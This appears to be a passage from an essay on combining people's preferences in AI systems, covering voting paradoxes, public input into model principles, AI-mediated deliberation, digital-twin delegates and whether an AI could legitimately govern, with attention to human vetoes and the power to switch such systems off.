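- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time. The hospital beats the school 12–11, the school beats the bypass 13–10 and the bypass beats the hospital 15–8. To break the circle, the method ignores the narrowest of these results, and the school wins.

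All three methods are respectable. When a town picks one, it is deciding whether, for example, broad acceptability matters more than having many keen supporters, and it can't work that out from the ballots.

Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so the town could instead ask how strongly people feel. Each resident might score every option from 0 to 10, and a program would add up the scores. Ruth may give the bypass 10 because lorries shake her house all night, while Owen gives the school 10 because it is his favourite, even though he only mildly prefers it. Nobody has measured whether Ruth and Owen care equally, so counting their scores equally is a decision about fairness.

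People can also exaggerate. Suppose two people give a proposal 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If she gives it 3, the average is 5, but by giving it 0 she can lower the average to 4, which is closer to what she wants. Using the middle score instead of the average removes this incentive, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, because the middle score is 6 either way. But the middle score doesn't reflect how strongly she objects.

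Restricting the options can also prevent circles. If the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other rate. Many political choices don't lie along a line, though, and somebody has to decide to present them as if they did. Cutting the list to two options always prevents a circle, but it gives power to whoever chooses the two. In the first vote, the hospital wins if the town drops the bypass, the school wins if it drops the hospital, and the bypass wins if it drops the school.

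### How AI training already combines people's views

Developers of language models face the same problem whenever raters disagree. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the usual training method treats ratings as measurements of one true standard of quality, and disagreement as random error. If the raters have different values, the method is implicitly combining their preferences. The raters may not be typical of the public either, since developers have often recruited them through websites for casual online work.

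*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method implicitly uses a voting rule, the Borda count. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A program then scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the program would rank the answers exactly as a Borda count does. Real training has limited data, so the match is approximate.

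The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot, but critics say it rewards blandness. The count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer an answer supporting rent caps to one opposing them, so the supporting answer wins. If the model adds a slightly clumsier version of the opposing answer, and every rater ranks it just below the original, the original opposing answer wins instead.

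| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports caps | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Opposes caps | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| Opposes caps, clumsier | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The original opposing answer now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about rent caps. Language models easily produce dozens of near-copies, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest having several people rank the same answers, then combining their rankings by an openly chosen rule before training begins. Someone would still have to choose the rule, but outsiders could at least see it and object.

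### Letting the public write the principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public directly what principles a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could then add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

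Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has about 87% support overall, but scores 0.67 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, although slightly fewer people agree with it.

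Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively rather than refuse to answer. The results are encouraging, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

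*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula protects minorities more than simple majority rule would, since no statement could pass without at least 72% support in both groups. But it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. Deaf participants who voted like everyone else on most statements would have had no veto over the one statement that affected them.

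The formula selects for agreement, which is a more serious limit for anyone who hopes to govern this way. It will accept "the AI should never sexually harass users" and reject most statements that divide the two groups. A government built on the surviving principles would have little guidance on the issues where it would need it most, such as abortion or tax.

OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise for its Model Spec in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and the company compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI treated the public's rankings as advice, changing the document on some points and leaving it alone on others.

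An earlier experiment trained an AI to win votes instead of giving it written principles. In "Democratic AI", published in 2022, Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four play an investment game. The players started with unequal sums and could pay into a shared fund. The fund grew, and then an AI or a rival scheme divided it among them. The AI's scheme partly made up for the unequal start and gave little to players who had held back their money. It won a majority of votes against each of several standard alternatives, including an equal split. Nobody had programmed this compromise, but the researchers had made popularity the AI's goal, and a system that needs only a majority can sometimes win by pleasing three players at the expense of the fourth.

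### The Habermas Machine

People could not talk to one another in any of these exercises, though discussion often changes what people think. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine was an attempt to include it. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised communication as a way to reach mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

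1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

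The process takes about 15 minutes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that 5,734 people took part in the original trial. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The team repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public and again found that views converged on some topics. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the trial used a model called Chinchilla in April and May 2023, so a newer model would probably write better drafts.

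In the first round, the machine's statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, they gave minority opinions more weight than that. Some people would call this a bias and others a safeguard. Tessler and colleagues say that designers could also amplify minority voices on purpose by changing the voting rule.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the machine just found wording that nobody minded. The fall in division suggests that at least some people changed their minds, but it doesn't show why. The worry about wording is serious in politics. People on both sides of the valley dispute might endorse "The authority should protect emergency care while spending public money responsibly," but the authority still wouldn't know whether to close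 the hospital.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) later found a trade-off of this kind in *Habermolt*, which compared ten ways of producing one statement from many opinions. No method was best at both representing everybody's views and being specific enough for a policymaker to draft from. This is an early result, since there were only ten discussions and two language models judged the statements.

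### Software that stands in for each citizen

Discussion takes time, and the software delegates that Hidalgo and Lavi propose would save their owners that time. A related idea, which Jamie Susskind calls data democracy, is to infer what people want from their purchases, travel and online activity. Lechterman objects that such data may reveal people's vices better than their values. For example, someone who scrolls through bad news late into the night probably doesn't want more of it.

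A delegate would at least have its owner's own statements to work from. Still, Lavi, who supports the idea, sees two dangers that better technology wouldn't remove. The delegates would get most of their information about the world from digital media, so anyone who could manipulate that information might sway millions of votes at once. Someone powerful would also have to set up the system, even though it would take power away from powerful people.

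The delegates would also have to be accurate. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested this in a study published in September 2026. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand people who had answered its surveys. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a person's age, education, race, income, party and voting record, along with 71 further details from an earlier survey, many of them political opinions. The model then answered a new survey as that person, one question at a time.

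Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* The average error was larger for Republicans (16 points) than for Democrats (14), and larger for black adults (15) than for white adults (12.5). The twins also understated how much people disagree, as on abortion:

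| Abortion should be | Real adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The twins' overall split on whether abortion should be legal is almost exactly right. But a parliament of twins would have no one to represent the one American in nine who wants to ban all abortions. Other errors were much cruder. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins believed China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of actual Americans.

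The twins also missed changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' answers put it at 46% both times. Most of the error concerned Republicans, whose support had weakened. A delegate like this would have kept voting for the president on behalf of people who no longer supported him.

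In another test, researchers built twins of more than 1,000 people from long interviews and got more favourable results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that these twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on a major American social survey, meaning that they matched people's answers 85% as well as people reproduced their own when asked again. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, for example, a twin with this score matches them 68% of the time.

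That figure and Pew's 12 points can both be right because they measure different things. The first measures how often a twin matches its owner, while the second compares totals. The result of a vote depends heavily on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose 52% of citizens support a law and 48% oppose it. If one in ten delegates on each side votes the wrong way, support comes out at 51.6% and the law still passes. If only the supporters' delegates err at that rate, support falls to 46.8% and the law fails, even though fewer delegates voted the wrong way. Pew's results suggest that the errors often lean in one direction. For example, the twins overstated Republicans' approval of Israel by 37 points.

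Pew simulated individuals, as a delegate would have to, although its researchers say that asking a model to estimate a whole population's views is generally more accurate. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that its twins could reproduce overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. Newer models may do better, but they would still need up-to-date information about the people they represent, and the choice of model would matter. When Pew tried GPT-5.1 on some of the questions, the simulated public looked more extreme than the real one, whereas Claude's looked more moderate.

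Real delegates have also written similar opinions. On Habermolt, a public website where 159 AI agents discussed issues for their users, Low and colleagues found that the opinions agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer profiles didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the opinions partly reflected the model rather than the users. If so, the model's developer would again be supplying some of the values.

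Even a perfect delegate would leave out the effect of public debate. Lechterman notes that many theorists of democracy think people work out what they want by arguing with each other. A farmer who has always opposed the bypass might change his mind after hearing Ruth describe her nights, but his delegate would still vote against it.

### Who chooses the procedure

Each of these methods depends on choices someone made beforehand. In the Anthropic experiment, the organisers screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and removed others as irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. They also set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues disclose these choices and give sensible reasons for them, but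 other sensible people might have chosen differently.

Such choices could decide whether the valley hospital stays open. As with abortion, the result may depend on whom the health authority asks and how it words the question. How it combines the answers also matters. Suppose five people give *w*, the weight of a death in the valley, as 1, 1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5. Using the average, 1.9, would keep the hospital open, while using the middle value, 1.2, would close it.

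The public could vote on the procedure too, but that vote would need its own procedure, and so on without end. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine, replies, in Huang and colleagues' summary, that designers need principles that "are widely held to be fair", and don't have to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. They can find these principles through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who disagree about the principles may still accept the outcome of such a process.

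This seems right as far as it goes. Parties that disagree about tax can still agree to hold elections without first proving that their voting system is the best possible. The regress shows that no procedure is free of value premises, but Gabriel needs only a procedure that people with different values have reason to accept. His test also rules out many procedures, such as letting an authority see the public's suggested weights before it decides whether to use the average or the middle value, since it could then choose whichever gives its preferred result. An authority that commits to one rule before anyone has suggested a weight can't do this.

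The difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as "arbitrary". Valley residents may say that people who could lose their hospital should have more say, while city residents may say that everyone should count equally. Both principles are respectable, and whichever one the authority adopts will look like an arbitrary advantage to the other side. A fair vote on abortion will also not satisfy the losing side if it thinks a fundamental right was at stake. Gabriel's reply works best where people disagree less about fairness than about policy.

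Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and campaigners in the United States argued over a formula for allocating kidneys for transplant. The formula relied on waiting time and expected years of life, and some people thought it unfair to the elderly. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, even though the people involved shared the aim of making good use of the kidneys.

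## Whether good decisions would give an AI the right to rule

Suppose a country agrees, after years of consultation, on what its health service is for, and an AI system pursues those aims better than any minister ever has. The system decides to close a valley's hospital. The residents believe the closure is wrong and block the road to stop the removal vans, and the police clear them away. Did the residents have a duty to let the vans through, or did the police only have the power to move them?

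Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from the ability to make good ones. Some philosophers think that enough ability can give someone this right, while others think that ability alone never does.

### Results as a source of authority

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account on which good results can be enough. He called it the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people it commands. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that a legitimate authority must meet:

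1. **Normal justification.** People act better on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority's commands than if they don't.
2. **Independence.** On the matter in question, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. **Dependence.** The authority's commands come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

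During a drought, 400 farmers might draw water from one river. Each has reason to save her own crops and not to leave the farms downstream dry, but none knows how much the others will take. An AI system with gauges along the river could give each farm a daily quota. If the farmers would share the water better by keeping to the quotas than by using their own judgement, the system meets the first condition.

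Raz thought that a binding command replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A farmer whose field looks dry shouldn't reconsider every morning whether to obey the system, because she would then lose the benefit of its better information.

The three conditions don't require the authority to be human or elected. An AI might meet them quite easily on a matter like this, and might do better than a water board whose chairman owns a farm. But Raz accepted that authority can vary from person to person, so a government's rules on drug safety may not bind a pharmacologist who knows more than the regulator. An AI that met the conditions for most people would therefore still lack the authority over everyone that governments claim.

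The independence condition exempts choices such as whom to marry, what to believe and which career to follow. Raz thought that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by making such choices. An AI that could perfectly predict which marriages would be happy would still have no right to choose people's spouses.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers politics. No resident of the valley could decide the hospital's future alone, so the closure takes no personal choice away from anyone. The residents may still want to govern themselves together, but Raz gave this little weight. On Kirby's reading, consent to a regime or identification with it can tip the balance only when the regime nearly passes the test anyway. Rondel (2012) objects in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the quality of outcomes can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. People who lose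 a referendum often think they ought to accept the result even though they still consider it a mistake, which is hard to explain if only the quality of the decision matters.

The dependence condition creates a problem for AI technocracy, in which parliament sets the system's goals. The system's commands reflect the residents' own reasons only if those goals do. A system told to recover as much benefit money as possible would fail this condition, however accurate its calculations were.

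It is also hard to check whether the valley's residents would act better on their reasons by accepting the closure. The farmers roughly agree on what a good way to share the water would look like, but judging the residents' case requires knowing how strong their reason to save strangers in the city is. Raz thought that there are facts about such things. An AI might even know them, but the residents would have no way of telling whether it did.

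Raz seems at one point to set the condition that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work, which allow a government to act on true beliefs about the good life that its citizens reject. If the condition stands, an excellent AI has no authority until people have good grounds for believing that it is excellent. A few dry summers might give the farmers those grounds, but judging a pension reform would take decades. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that under Raz's account, subjects need to assess only an authority's record, not its reasoning. Rost adds that they might be unable to do even that if the system were far more capable than they were.

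### Why knowing better is not enough

The philosopher David Estlund objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it a fallacy to conclude that someone who knows best therefore has a right to rule.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects similarly that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose a dentist tells a patient to floss. The patient would do better by treating this as an order, but if she ignores it she is only being foolish. She hasn't disobeyed anyone, and the dentist can't fine her. A defender of Raz could answer that a patient's teeth are her own business, whereas a farmer who takes too much water harms her neighbours. That is true, but then the farmer seems to owe the duty to her neighbours, and it doesn't yet follow that she owes obedience to the system that calculated her quota.

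Estlund was arguing against epistocracy, which Brennan favours. The case for epistocracy starts from two plausible premises, that some political outcomes are better than others and that some people are better at judging which ones are. It concludes that those people should have the power. Replacing "some people" with "an AI" gives a simple argument for AI government.

Estlund doesn't need to deny either premise. He holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. "Qualified" excludes mad or vicious objections, so a racist can't veto a law by refusing to accept equality. But Estlund thinks people can reasonably refuse to be ruled by the educated, because the educated may share some bias that nobody has identified yet. Citizens could object to rule by an AI for the same reason. Researchers have repeatedly found political slants in models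 already in use, so a citizen can reasonably suspect another one, even if she can't say what it is.

Sætra replies to the worry about unequal power by suggesting that AI technocracy might make people more equal than any democracy does, since everyone would be equally free to debate society's direction and "equally deprived of participation in policy formation". This would remove one insult, because no citizen would have more power than another for having a degree. But the subjects of an absolute king are also equally deprived of participation. The exclusion would also not be quite equal, because the staff who build and run the system would have influence that other citizens lacked.

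The weak point in Estlund's view is the word "qualified", which raises the same problem as Barry's appeal to what nobody could reasonably reject. If nearly everyone counts as qualified, someone will object to every possible government, including an elected one, but if few people do, whoever chooses them in effect decides which governments are acceptable. Estlund thinks democracy passes the test of acceptability because it doesn't require anyone to accept that a neighbour's judgement is superior. He also wants elections to produce better decisions than tossing a coin would, but he compares results only among arrangements that have already passed the test.

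The two sides therefore differ most when the stakes are high. Suppose an AI would prevent 10,000 deaths a year that elected governments would not. On Raz's view, a benefit of that size is the kind of benefit that gives an authority its right to rule. On Estlund's view, it gives a parliament an excellent reason to take the system's advice, and people may have a moral duty to follow that advice, but it doesn't give the system a right to their obedience.

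### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if this made its verdicts more accurate. A process that treated everyone with respect but reliably led to disaster would also be unacceptable.

He uses "algocracy" more broadly than it is used here, for any system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, even if officials still sign the decisions. His argument is short:

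1. Legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. People once shelved books with books and toys with toys. Software now assigns each item to wherever there is room, which saves space and time, but the workers can't find anything without its directions. The workers know what the system is for and roughly how it works. Danaher thinks this much knowledge would not be enough for citizens, because a state can force them to comply. He thinks they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision, though not every line of code.

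A person who wants to appeal a decision needs to know the specific reason for it. A tenant who is told that she has lost her housing benefit because "the system identifies claims that are likely to be wrong" has nothing specific to dispute. If the letter says that she was away for more than 13 weeks, she can produce her hospital records to explain her absence.

Danaher expected such explanations to be hard to get. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, programs that learn from data may follow no pattern a person could state, and each program depends on many others. Today's language models will readily write the tenant a clear letter, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the decision, so she could refute them without addressing its actual cause.

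A partial solution is to check the decision without explaining how the machine reached it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that when nobody can explain each output, governments should publish stable principles for the system, send plain-language reasons for serious decisions, and guarantee a review by someone impartial who can change the result. A tribunal could then decide whether the law and the facts justify stopping the tenant's benefit, and restore the money if they don't, without knowing why the program stopped it. This works well for benefits because there is a rule to check against, but less well for the valley hospital, where a tribunal would have to decide for itself how much weight to give a death in the valley.

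Sætra thinks the worry about opacity is weaker than it looks, because people can judge a tax system by its results without knowing how anyone designed it. He also argues that if nothing is hidden, a decision is transparent by definition, even if people have a hard time understanding it. That conclusion is hasty, because a government could publish all the billions of numbers inside a model without making the tenant any better able to appeal. Judging by results also suits the treasury better than it suits her, because a system that wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand has excellent results even if the refused claim is hers.

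### Taking part, answering and correcting

Sætra says few people take much part in politics now, and that more might if politics dealt only with fundamental values, which are easier to discuss than pension formulas. He points to WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and participants thought it was fairer.

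That is a good model for a food bank, where the people involved knew the work and could see what each change did. Voting on a country's values in the abstract is harder. Most people favour both liberty and security, and they find out how much of one they would give up for the other when a government proposes to read their messages. If the system decides all such proposals, citizens lose these chances to learn what their own values imply.

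To make the system accountable, Sætra suggests either holding its producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to supervise it. A court can make a company pay for a faulty product, but voters can't remove the company's directors over a policy that is lawful and competently made but hated. Voters could elect a council, but its members would need to understand the system well enough to challenge it, and Sætra concedes that few people can. He calls educating the population and organising such a council a vital precondition. If the council also set the system's goals, as he proposes, its members would be politicians, with the careers and party loyalties that the AI was supposed to remove.

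Some people want accountability in order to punish officials who deserve it, and others want it to discourage later officials from making the same mistakes. McEvoy thinks the second aim matters more and that software can serve it better than people do. She argues that politicians often repeat their predecessors' mistakes, whereas engineers can correct a system and every copy of it after a bad decision, so that no office makes the same mistake again.

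She is right that sacking a minister often changes nothing, because the successor inherits the same department, formula and savings target. But correction is only one part of accountability. Rost uses a standard division into three parts: people can see what an institution does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. A software update doesn't give anybody an explanation or compensation, and somebody has to decide to make it. During Robodebt, tribunals repeatedly found the error and the people in charge didn't correct it, though the threat of losing their jobs might have helped.

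More fundamentally, voters can remove a government without proving that it made a mistake. Even if it carried out its own programme perfectly, they can vote it out because they want lower taxes or more hospitals. McEvoy's method has no equivalent, because it only corrects errors, and people who disagree about values will disagree about whether the system's decision was an error.

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why the power of removal matters even if nobody needs to use it. He holds that a person is unfree if someone could interfere with her as he pleased, whether or not he does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, Rost argues, even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest and control what it did.

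### What people say they want

Majority support for rule by an AI might seem to answer these objections. The most widely quoted evidence is a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some politicians with AI. The Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. When the centre asked in 2019 about letting an AI make important decisions about the running of the country, only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour.

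Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differ greatly. The 2021 question involves having fewer politicians, which many people would like whatever replaced them. Open's *AI and Democracy* mentions a 2020 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of adults in France and the United States said their political system needed major changes. People who support giving seats to an AI may be expressing the same dissatisfaction. Under the 2021 proposal, people would also keep most seats and could outvote the AI.

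Open calls it unsurprising that support was highest in China, arguing that an AI government, like China's, would base its claim to rule on results. That may be so, but Chinese citizens would also be giving up less than Europeans would, because they don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections. The samples averaged only about 250 people per country, which is too few to say much about small differences.

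In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people each judged one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or the two deciding together. People thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and of the resulting policies. They tended to regard the AI on its own as illegitimate. This suggests that many people will accept an AI helping to govern but not governing alone, although the participants were judging descriptions of arrangements they had not lived under.

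People's behaviour is also informative. In 2022 a Danish artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party, whose human members promised to carry out a programme written by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The party did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, which surveys can measure. This belief matters because people who hold it pay their taxes and obey inconvenient rules without being forced to. Even a competent AI might face constant resistance if people didn't hold this belief about it. But the belief can be false, as it was when many people believed in the divine right of kings. Citizens might approve of an AI because they think it has no political slant, and change their minds when they see the test results. And if 51% want an AI to govern, that doesn't explain why the other 49% must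 obey it, unless a fair procedure already lets majorities decide such things.

Raz asks whether people would in fact act better by obeying, and Estlund asks what qualified people *could* accept, which may differ from what they accept now. A poll can't settle either question, but approval is still useful evidence for both. Widespread refusal may mean that people have noticed a harm the system's designers missed.

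### Advice, veto and elected goals

Most serious proposals leave people some part in the decision. The arrangements differ in what a citizen can challenge and whom voters can remove.

| Arrangement | What citizens can contest | Whom voters can remove | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only advises | The official's decision and her reasons for it | The politicians who decide | They accept every recommendation |
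| The AI decides, and a person can veto | The decision, and the failure to veto it | Whoever holds the veto, if elected | The veto becomes a formality |
| Elected politicians set goals, and the AI chooses the means | The goals, and single measures if a court or council can overturn them | Those who set the goals | The system settles value questions that the goals left open |

Countries already have something close to a system in which elected politicians set goals and experts decide how to meet them. The British government gives the Bank of England a target for inflation, and the Bank sets interest rates without asking voters. Many people regard this as legitimate. But inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every month, members of parliament can question the Bank's governor, and parliament could take the power back. Rost argues that delegation of this kind works because the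 legislature can monitor the experts and revoke their powers. An AI technocracy would be easiest to defend where it shared these features, as it might in managing a river or a power grid. A parliament that asked an AI for "a fair health service" would find it hard to tell whether the system had succeeded, because fairness is not a single number.

A human veto seems like the natural safeguard, and EU data protection law has a version of it. People generally have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. An organisation might try to get round this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this tactic by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

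But the court could not make lenders think for themselves, and there is a good reason officials might not. Suppose a system is right about 95% of benefit claims and an official about 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. In 100 claims, there will be about 19 where only the system is right and 4 where only the official is, so when they disagree, the system is right about five times in six. An official who knows this and wants to get the most claims right should never overrule the system, unless she can tell which disagreements it has got wrong. She also has a selfish reason to agree, because people will blame her if she wrongly overrules the system, whereas she can blame the system if she follows it into a mistake.

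Danaher gives the example of chess, where for some years teams of people and computers played better than either did alone. The strongest human players were not always the best team members, because they second-guessed the computer too often. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing a mistake, even when the algorithm had done better overall. An official may therefore wrongly defer to a system for years, then wrongly stop trusting it after one scandal.

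A veto is most useful when the official has information that the system lacks. She may have met the claimant, or noticed that the rule has produced an absurd result. An authority could protect this kind of judgement by having officials record their own view of some cases before they see the system's decision, or by planting errors to check whether anyone catches them. It could also judge officials by the quality of their reasons instead of how often they accept the system's decisions. These checks take time, and a government that bought the system to save money will be tempted to cut them.

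Vetoes over single decisions also matter less than the power to end the whole arrangement. Sætra's defence is conditional on backup systems and the ability to scale the AI back. The legal power to scale it back is easy to write into a statute, and the Albanian court insisted that officials remain responsible for what they do with such a tool, but the practical power can still disappear. Once a system has planned every hospital for twenty years, the people who knew how to do it will have retired, and a parliament that wanted to switch the system off would have nobody to take over. To prevent this, a country might have to let people keep planning the hospitals in one region, even if the system would plan them better and some patients there would die as a result.
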